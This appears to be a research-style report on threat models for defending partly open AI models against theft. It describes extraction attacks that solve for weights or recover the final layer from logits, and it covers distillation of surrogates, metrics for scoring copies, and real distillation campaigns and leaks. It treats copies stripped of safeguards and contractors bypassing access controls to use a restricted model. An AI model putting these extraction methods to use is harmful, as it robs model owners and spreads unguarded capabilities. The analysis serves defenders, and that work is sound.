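# Threat models for protecting deployed AI models against theft: what counts as a realistic attacker when part of the model is open

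## What a partly open model is and what it means to steal one

A partly open model is an AI model whose owner lets users see, run or adapt some of its parts and keeps the others secret. The hidden part may be a few of the model's layers, the changes a company has made to a freely available model, or a key needed to use the numbers stored on a user's device. This is a compromise between two older arrangements, in which a company either keeps the model on its own servers and sells answers or publishes it for anyone to download. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls that choice a dilemma, because users have to send private data to a hosted model, but a developer who publishes a model gives up control of it.

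Researchers have designed many protections for the hidden parts of a model, and other researchers have broken a good number of them. The two groups often assume different attackers. A protection may be designed to stop a curious phone owner with no special tools, then be broken in an experiment where the attacker is an expert who has already downloaded a similar public model. The model's owner learns something from such an experiment only if its attacker resembles someone the owner might face.

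### From input text to output scores

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the outputs are useful. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms the list and passes it on. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the layers fit together has the model.

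Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists travel through the layers, where a step called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text. Engineers call the layers nearest the input the bottom layers and those nearest the output the top layers. What leaves the top layer is one list of numbers from which the model can choose the next token. A last table of weights converts that list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole path as

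f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the input text, g(p) is the list of numbers the top layer outputs, W is the last table of weights, and softmax is a formula that turns logits into probabilities adding up to one. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In Meta's LLaMA models, g(p) has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W turns a short list into a much longer one. Carlini and colleagues used this difference in length in an attack described below.

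Fine-tuning and distillation both start from an existing model. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical notes or computer code. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It is common and lawful, and developers use it on their own models. Cursor, for example, trained small helper layers to predict its coding model's scores, which made the model faster to run. People can also use distillation to copy somebody else's model without permission.

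A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), runs code and holds data so that the machine's owner cannot read them. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts the operating system and maintenance staff with physical access among the adversaries that an enclave can keep out. Like most of this literature, it assumes that the enclave itself is secure and leaves aside side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. Running an entire network inside an enclave can slow it by a factor of up to 50, because the enclave cannot use an ordinary graphics chip (GPU), the processor that does most AI arithmetic. Some expensive GPUs now have their own protection. In June 2024 one of them, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090 without that protection. Researchers are therefore interested in putting only a small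 part of the model inside the enclave.

### Forms of partial openness

At the closed end, users hold no part of the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider charges by the token and runs the model behind an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends inputs and gets answers back. A customer who sends prompts to a hosted Claude or GPT model and receives only text has this form of access. It is the baseline for more open forms. The black-box reference is what an attacker can achieve from answers alone, and a protection for a partly open model is meant to keep the attacker from doing any better.

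Some APIs return scores along with the answers. When Carlini and colleagues ran their attack, OpenAI's API gave users the log-probabilities (logarithms of the softmax outputs) of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Both features are useful to developers, but they also give an attacker far more information per query than a sentence of text does.

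A private fine-tune of a public base model is open in a different sense. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion weights, as the base of Cursor's own coding model. Cursor trained it further on a large body of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task and in this case updated all the weights. Cursor, now called Grok Build, used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5. Since anyone can download Kimi K2.5, the hidden part is the difference between its weights and those of Cursor's model, and that difference is not confined to particular layers.

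Other designs do draw such a boundary. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOLID, which locks a few bottom layers in secure hardware and releases the rest for the customer to fine-tune.

Finally, an owner can scramble all the weights, for instance by secretly reordering them, and put them on the user's device. An enclave on the device keeps the key that makes the scrambled model compute correctly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes this arrangement as a lock and a key.

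### Why owners accept the risk

A hospital may want a language model that can read patient records and that it can fine-tune on its own notes. Huang and colleagues point out that strict rules forbid such organisations from uploading sensitive data to an outside service, which rules out both the ordinary API and the fine-tuning services that some model companies sell. The hospital therefore has to run the model on its own systems. The model's owner may well refuse to publish all the weights, because published weights cannot be recalled and users can fine-tune away its safety measures. If the owner instead releases most of the layers and locks a few, the hospital can customise the model and the owner keeps some control.

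In other cases, the reason is delay or a bad connection. Saini and colleagues give self-driving cars and robots as examples where a remote server is too slow or too unreliable. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) adds bandwidth as a reason. Cost matters too. A company that starts from Kimi K2.5 does not have to pay to train a trillion-weight model from scratch. A user who already owns a cheap GPU can run most of a partly locked model on it, whereas full protection requires an expensive one.

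Large vendors have begun to meet the demand for local deployment in another way. Shirodkar (2025), who heads Google Distributed Cloud, announced that customers could run Google's Gemini models on their own premises, including on systems cut off from the internet. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, said data rules had kept customers in the public sector, healthcare and finance away from the cloud versions, and credited the confidential computing built into its Blackwell processors with making this possible. A hospital has little use for a partly open model if it can afford such machines and doesn't need to alter the model's layers. Locked layers and disguised weights make most sense on cheaper hardware, or where the customer insists on fine-tuning. Most published designs for them are still research prototypes.

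### Copying files, computing weights, training a surrogate

People speak of "stealing a model" for three quite different acts.

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weight files. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but must still get them out of the data centre unnoticed. This is hard because the files are large. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 fills about a terabyte. A thief who succeeds has the same model as the owner. The choice of which layers to lock doesn't affect a break-in at the owner's own servers, so the outcome depends on ordinary computer security.

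An attacker can also compute hidden weights from what the model lets outsiders observe. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave the first demonstration of copying through a prediction API. Their targets were small statistical models on the services of Amazon and BigML, which they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. One of the model types was logistic regression, which in its simplest form answers a yes-or-no question with a probability

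P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is an input of d numbers, and w and β are the d + 1 secret weights. An attacker who sees P can rearrange the formula into ln(P / (1 − P)) = w·x + β. Each query now gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for every weight. Against Amazon, 650 queries and 70 seconds yielded a copy of a digit-recognition model that agreed with the original on every input tested. When a service hid its probabilities and returned bare labels, copying some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

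A whole transformer is far too complex to solve this way, but its last layer can be recovered. Suppose g(p) has h numbers. Every list of logits is W times some list of h numbers, so all of them lie in a space of only h dimensions, however large the vocabulary. The attacker collects logits for more than h different prompts, stacks them into a matrix and counts the independent directions to find h. A standard decomposition of the same matrix then gives W, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

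That left every other layer untouched. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. Their survey mostly covers APIs, however, and a partly open model reveals more. Its users can often see the numbers passed between the hidden and released parts, which an API never shows. Saini and colleagues used numbers of this kind to undo a disguise with algebra.

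The remaining route ignores the hidden weights and imitates what they do. Zhao and colleagues define it formally. The attacker sends inputs x₁ to x_N to the target model M_T, with N no larger than the query budget B, records the answers, and looks for the surrogate

M_S = argmin over M of Σ L(M(xᵢ), M_T(xᵢ))

where L measures how far two answers differ. In words, the attacker distils the target. The surrogate's weights may look nothing like the original's, and a thief who wants a working product will not care. Researchers score the result by its accuracy on some task or by its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong.

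Partial openness helps this attacker most directly. An attacker with only API access has to train the surrogate on the model's answers, either from scratch or starting from a public model. When only some layers are locked, the attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments keeps the released layers as they are, fills in the locked ones with random weights, and trains from there. The question is then how much the locked layers are worth to a thief who already has the rest.

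### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model states which attacker a protection is meant to withstand. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Huang and colleagues divide their threat model the same way. The goal covers what the attacker wants and what would count as success. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows or has before the attack, such as the model's architecture or a public starting model. An attacker who also knows how the protection works is called adaptive. Capability covers what the attacker can do and observe during the attack, especially the access level and the query budget.

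*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much each of these matters. It tests five published ways of splitting an image classifier between an enclave and the GPU of a user's device. One of them, Magnitude, places the largest 1% of the weights in the enclave, together with some simple non-linear steps, and leaves the rest exposed. The app shows the user only a label, such as "cat". One classifier is AlexNet, a small network trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With no protection, a thief gets the model itself, which is right 83.72% of the time. A surrogate trained on the labels is right 24.38% of the time when the whole model is in the enclave, and this is the black-box reference.

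Magnitude's designers had shown that it worked against attackers who had neither a public starting model nor public data. Zhang and colleagues instead considered an attacker who downloaded a public model, overwrote its weights with the exposed ones and trained the result on the target's labels, using fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size. The surrogate reached 65.97%, about 2.7 times the black-box reference, so the protection had failed for an owner worried about copying.

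The same attacker might instead want to find out whether a particular photograph was in the training data, which could matter a good deal if the pictures were medical scans. Guessing succeeds half the time. The attack succeeded 67.25% of the time against the unprotected AlexNet and 52.67% against the same protected AlexNet as before, so Magnitude reduced it almost to guessing. But on CIFAR100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the attack still succeeded 71.31% of the time.

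Even the good result depends on whether the attacker sees only labels or also confidence scores. The 67.25% came from an attack that used the unprotected model's confidence scores. An enclave only withholds those scores, so if the app displayed "cat, 93%" instead of "cat", the attacker could run the same attack on the protected model and should do about as well as if there were no enclave. Zhang and colleagues did not test this variant, but the conclusion follows from how they built the comparison. They had grounds for assuming that attackers see only labels, since all 24 Android apps they inspected returned nothing more. That assumption may not hold for a language model, which gives its user whole paragraphs, so an owner needs to check what the deployed system returns before relying on it.

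## First step: state what the attacker wants and what would count as success

On CIFAR10, Magnitude hid AlexNet's training photographs fairly well but failed to stop a thief from copying the classifier. An owner whose only stated goal is to "protect the model" cannot tell from this result whether to use Magnitude. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that a defender has to name the kind of copying to prevent.

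### Three goals

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes two motives for copying a model. Thieves want the model for its economic value and would rather own a copy than pay for every answer. Attackers doing reconnaissance want a copy whose internals they can study to help them attack the original. The paper sets out three goals, which differ in how closely the surrogate M_S has to match the target model M_T.

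Functional equivalence is the strictest:

M_S(x) = M_T(x) for every possible input x

"Every possible input" includes random noise that no customer would send. But the weights need not match. In many networks, doubling everything that feeds into a neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer) and halving the weights leading out of it gives exactly the same answers, so nobody who sees only the answers can tell the changed network from the original.

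Fidelity asks for agreement only on the inputs that matter to the attacker, who tries to maximise

Pr[M_S(x) = M_T(x)], with x drawn from those inputs

Task accuracy drops the target from the formula altogether:

Pr[M_S(x) = y], with x drawn from the task and y its correct answer

This is the easiest goal, since the surrogate does not have to reproduce the target's mistakes. It may even beat the target.

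An attacker who trains a surrogate will not reach functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small clothing-image classifier with about 90% accuracy, and gave the attacker its exact training set. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random noise. Starting from the same random weights and showing the images in the same order raised agreement on ordinary test images only to 93.7%, because arithmetic on graphics chips varies from run to run. If the owner had defined theft as 99% fidelity, a model made by rerunning the owner's own training would not have counted as a copy. To reach functional equivalence, an attacker must compute the weights directly, as in the equation-solving attacks on logistic regression.

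### Scoring a surrogate

On a test of N inputs, the probabilities become simple counts. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give the usual definitions, in which 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false:

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[M_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[M_S(xᵢ) = M_T(xᵢ)]

Suppose we give a target model and two surrogates a ten-question test with four options per question. One surrogate, Mimic, reproduces the target's answer patterns, and the other, Rival, has learned the subject.

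| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | B | A |
| Target | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | A | C | B |
| Mimic | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | A | C | D |
| Rival | A | C | B | D | A | C | C | D | B | A |

The target gets six of the ten questions right. Mimic also gets six right, for an accuracy of 60%, and matches the target's answer on nine, for a fidelity of 90%. Rival has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 50%. The two measures can differ this much because the target makes many mistakes. If the target and a surrogate were each right 95% of the time, they would agree on at least 90% of the questions.

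Fidelity and accuracy can also diverge when the target is a commercial service. Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, copied several services that recognise emotions in faces. They used four photograph collections against Amazon's service, and their surrogate had its highest fidelity and its lowest accuracy on the same collection. For free text, exact agreement is too strict a test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, use BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two passages are, and find that the ranking of attacks changes with the metric.

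Transferability measures how useful a surrogate is for preparing attacks. The attacker takes inputs that both models handle correctly and alters each one slightly, from x to x′, until the surrogate gets it wrong. Then the attacker tries the altered inputs on the target:

Transferability = (1/N) Σ 1[M_T(x′ᵢ) ≠ M_T(xᵢ)]

Mimic and the target both answer questions 1 to 6 correctly. The attacker then adds a misleading sentence to each question that makes Mimic answer wrongly. If three of the six altered questions also make the target answer wrongly, transferability is 50%. This percentage depends heavily on how much the attacker may change. In twelve papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the largest permitted change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, so the scores are not comparable across papers.

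### What the owner stands to lose

An owner who fears a cheaper competitor should measure a copy's accuracy on the tasks customers pay for. The rival's customers don't care whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the original, and they may not care about most of its abilities. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a surrogate trained to copy only some of an image classifier's classes scored higher than one trained to copy all of them with the same number of queries. A competitor who wants only a general model's coding skill has an easier job than an average score over many subjects would suggest.

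The attacker's goal also includes cost. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats saving on training costs as the main incentive to steal a model, and finds that attackers often save less than the literature assumes. Many published attacks work because the attacker already has data similar to the target's training data, and having such data matters more than choosing queries cleverly. A company with a lot of suitable data might have been able to train a decent model without stealing one.

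If the attacker wants a copy to practice attacks on, accuracy is a poor measure of success. Fidelity and transferability are the right measures, and the test has to include the unusual inputs an attacker would use. The clothing classifier's surrogates seemed faithful on ordinary images but much less so on altered ones. An attacker who wants to learn what was in the training data needs a surrogate that matches the target's confidence as well as its answers.

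An unlicensed copy is a more ordinary loss. A customer who has paid to run a partly locked model on ten machines removes the lock and runs it on a hundred. The customer's software depends on the model's particular behaviour and needs a drop-in replacement, so success is measured by the copy's fidelity to the original on the customer's own work. Functional equivalence would be ideal, and an attack that recovers the key to disguised weights achieves it.

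The fourth loss is a copy without safeguards, and fidelity can be a misleading measure of it. Suppose the target refuses a hundred requests for help with computer break-ins. A surrogate that refuses all hundred has perfect fidelity on them but is useless to this attacker, who wants one that answers them competently. The owner has to measure how often the surrogate complies and how good its help is, neither of which an ordinary exam tests.

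### Counting only what the attacker gained

All these scores have a weakness when part of the model is public. A surrogate that scores nearly as well as Cursor's coding model may owe most of its score to Kimi K2.5, the public model it started from. The owner needs to know what the attack added:

gap closed = (surrogate score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The starting score is what the attacker could reach before the attack. The fraction of the gap closed is zero if the attack gained nothing and one if the surrogate matched the target. Suppose the target scores 70 on a multiple-choice exam and the surrogate scores 65. If the attacker started from random weights and could only guess among four options, the starting score was 25, and the attack closed (65 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 89% of the gap. If the attacker started from a public model that already scored 60, the attack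 closed (65 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 50%. The surrogate is equally good in both cases, but in the second the attacker gained only five points from the attack.

A plain ratio of surrogate score to target score, like the distillation ratio that Huang and colleagues use for SOLID, hides the difference because it gives 65/70, or 93%, in both cases. It also gives 25/70, or 36%, to a guesser who has stolen nothing. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50, that figure would be 71%. Some language-model tests correct for guessing by rescaling the scores. *CORE*, a set of 22 tasks that *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses, sets guessing to zero and a perfect score to one on each task. On that scale, the ratio in the example becomes 89%, the same as the gap closed from a start of 25. This removes the credit for guessing, but the surrogate still gets credit for the public model's 60 points.

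An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much the starting score can matter. Their target, an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 84.2% on a standard test with a thousand classes. The attacker had about 1.3 million public images and queried the target for labels on a tenth of them. The best surrogate reached 64.5%, which is 77% of the target's score. But the same training method reached 62.5% using the public labels for those images, with no access to the target. The attack met the paper's standard for success, which was to beat that baseline, but by the formula above it closed about 9% of the gap.

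The baseline in that experiment is a suitable starting score because it includes everything the attacker could have done without the target. An untouched public model would usually score lower, so using it as the baseline would credit the attack with improvements that the attacker's own data could have produced. Many papers don't report enough to calculate how much the attack itself contributed. Of the 47 works on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 do not report which weights the surrogate started from. Liu and colleagues name their starting model, a public Llama model with eight billion weights, but their tables omit its score before the attack.

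Human judges can think an imitation has caught up with the original when it has made little progress. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual knowledge. The models were small by today's standards, but the mismatch is a reason to measure the gap on the skills the hidden part is supposed to provide.

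Researchers who train strong models on the labels of weaker ones also use this formula, which they call "performance gap recovered", as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains. The formula fails if the starting model beats the target, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks such cases as invalid. For the owner of a partly open model, a starting model that beats the target means the hidden part adds nothing on this test.

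The other warning is about small gaps, and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises it for a test of 500 questions. On a test that size, chance typically moves a score of 65 by about two points either way. With only ten points between start and target, the "50% of the gap closed" could easily have come out at 30% or 70%. A test of 10,000 questions would narrow that range to about 45% to 55%.

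### Writing the condition down

A success condition names the test, the starting score and the shortfall the attacker would tolerate, meaning how far below the target a surrogate can fall and still serve the attacker's purpose. For a hospital model with a few locked layers, it might read:

> The attacker holds the released layers and the public base model. The attack succeeds if it produces a surrogate that scores at least 67 on the held-out clinical coding test. The target scores 70, and the best model the attacker could build without the attack scores 60.

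The tolerated shortfall here is three points. The owner would set it by judging at what score hospitals would start buying the copy, which is a commercial question that experiments can't settle. It is safer to fix the shortfall in points and calculate the percentage of the gap closed from it, because that percentage also depends on the starting score. A surrogate that scores 67 has closed 70% of the gap if it started at 60, but 93% if it started at 25. A rule that no attack may close more than 80% of the gap would therefore allow this surrogate in the first case and forbid it in the second, although hospitals would find it equally attractive in both. If the public model already scored 68, every attacker would meet the condition without doing anything, and the owner would need a test on which the locked layers make more difference.

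Each loss needs its own success condition because attackers differ in how close a copy they need. The customer with unlicensed machines may need a copy that behaves almost exactly like the original, because small changes in behaviour break the surrounding software. Someone rehearsing attacks can use a poor surrogate. If one in ten altered inputs that fool the surrogate also fools the target, the attacker can make ten and try them all. For a copy without safeguards, the owner might count the theft as successful if the copy gives enough help to make a harmful task feasible, even if it is well below the target's own ability.

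The success condition also has to specify which version of the surrogate is scored. Researchers often pick the best version using the target's test data, which a thief may not have. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) plots the results of an earlier attack on a CIFAR10 classifier, in which the surrogate's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without test images could have stopped at either point without knowing which surrogate was more accurate. If the threat model assumes the attacker has no such images, the owner should score the surrogate at a stopping point the attacker could have chosen without them.

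## Second step: decide who would try, from the record of real thefts

The success condition for the hospital model defines what a thief would have to achieve, but it does not show whether anyone would try. Sceptics doubt it, arguing that copying a model often costs as much as building one, that good open models leave little worth stealing, and that anyone determined to have a particular model would steal its files rather than work out its weights. If all three claims hold, many protections guard against attacks that nobody would attempt. Since 2023, companies and governments have published enough about real copying to test these claims, though far more of it concerns hosted models than partly open ones.

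### Does copying cost as much as building?

Several AI developers appear to have thought the saving from theft worth a large effort, although Shafran and colleagues question how much attackers really save. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies got it from resellers, who spread the requests over Anthropic's own API and other firms' cloud platforms.

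| Company | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer, so a cap on each account would have done little to limit the total. The average is rough because some of the accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests, and because the three campaigns differed greatly in size, with MiniMax alone making about four-fifths of the exchanges.

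All three were already training their own models and wanted particular skills for them, and none seems to have wanted a replica of Claude. Some of Claude's answers could serve directly as training examples. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could act as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns to give answers that Claude would grade highly, which need not match Claude's own. Fidelity would therefore understate what these attackers gained.

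Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that works this way treats a rival's model as a continuing source of training data, so an owner who releases better versions should expect the developer to target each one.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. But it describes that evidence only in outline, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has long supported limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation undermines them.

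Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world, not only in China, to extract the abilities of Google's models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English.

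The US government took up the accusation in 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies: the three Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six used the American companies' own APIs, cloud providers, services that bundle many models, and grey-market resellers.

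The agencies directly contradict the sceptics on cost. They say distillation gave these companies much shorter development times and lower spending, and is the core of their strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These errors don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to base a threat model on the advisory's finer details.

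### The replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory within days. A ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

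Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites an American official's account of a July meeting in Chengdu, where US officials warned that collecting model answers could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitment.

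The two sides disagree about the law and about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle how much it contributed. That would take something like the gap-closed calculation, starting from the score each company's model could have reached without answers from American models, and only the companies could supply that score.

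The legal dispute has limited importance for a threat model, because the ministry defends the practice in the same statement that denies wrongdoing, and AsiaOne's report rests partly on what Chinese researchers have openly published. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

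Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for powerful computers. The first sceptical claim is therefore sound for a thief who starts with nothing and wants the whole model, but much weaker for a developer who already has a good model and wants to add a skill. An attacker on a partly open model is usually closer to that developer, because they start with the released layers or the public base model.

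### Do good open models remove the motive?

Many would-be thieves, such as businesses that only want a capable general model, probably have little reason to steal one because cheaper models are good enough. DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 rivalled Claude Fable 5, then one of the most advanced models, on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that, for 98% of customers, the remaining difference isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

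Kimi K3 is a difficult case for the sceptics, though. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory accuses Moonshot of training it on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data. If the charge is true, Moonshot still had a motive to copy a competitor's model despite having strong models of its own. A company selling the second-best model gains a good deal from catching up with the best, even when its customers would hardly notice the difference. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published models that others build on, and all three appear on the agencies' list.

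Attackers also still have a motive to steal a model that can do something public models cannot, however good the public models are at other tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations because of the model's strong hacking skills. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* concluded that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had just gone up significantly.

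Legal barriers create another kind of demand. A would-be buyer in a country where the owner refuses to sell can't subscribe instead of stealing. A July 2026 Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to China's military widely used distillation from American models because they wanted small specialised models that could run locally without enormous computers. An owner who licenses a partly open model only in certain countries or to certain industries should assume that some of the people it turns away still want the model.

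The motive to attack a partly open model therefore depends on how much its hidden part adds over the best public alternative. In the hospital example, the target scores 70 on clinical coding, and the attacker could build a model that scores 60 without stealing anything. A rival would pay for the attack only if those ten points, or most of them, brought in enough hospital customers. If next year's public model scored 69, the rival would lose interest and the owner could relax the protection. The customer with unlicensed machines would be less likely to give up, because it needs this particular model.

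### Would a thief simply take the files?

The third sceptical claim has good support in RAND (2024), the American research organisation's study of how to secure the weights of advanced models. Reproducing a model takes data, computing power and training know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

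RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Recovery experiments cover only two of them, model extraction and model distillation. Most of the others are familiar from ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software, guessing passwords, bribing staff, or finding an extra copy in a less secure place. The experts agreed that they were very uncertain how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, and that insiders were a significant risk.

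RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that leaked irretrievably. The certain case is LLaMA, whose weights Meta had given to approved researchers before a copy spread across the internet in March 2023. The second is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks began with someone who had received the files legitimately, and neither required breaking into the developer's systems or computing the weights. A partly open model is meant to limit this kind of leak, because a customer who has only the released layers can't leak the hidden ones.

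More recent incidents involved outsiders who reached a company through its suppliers. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese, based on the Washington Post's reporting. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days trying to break the company's own software, failed, and turned to commercial tools that Anthropic used for office work. The agents reached salary details and internal chats about advanced models, but not model weights, the code of the AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude.

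Cathedral called the result a wake-up call about the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not fully followed the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the report for the Post, thought the problem was real and common, and said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The incident is evidence that a small team with AI agents can get into a leading laboratory's business systems, but it is weak evidence about whether such a team could steal the weights, which this one never reached.

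According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed Mythos Preview's web address and got in through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced the programme for the model's selected users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises an Anthropic safety report about contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Mythos Preview and other models. The two accounts may describe overlapping events. In the case the safety report describes, Anthropic lost control over who could use the model, but the contractors took no weights and had nothing to run once Anthropic shut them out.

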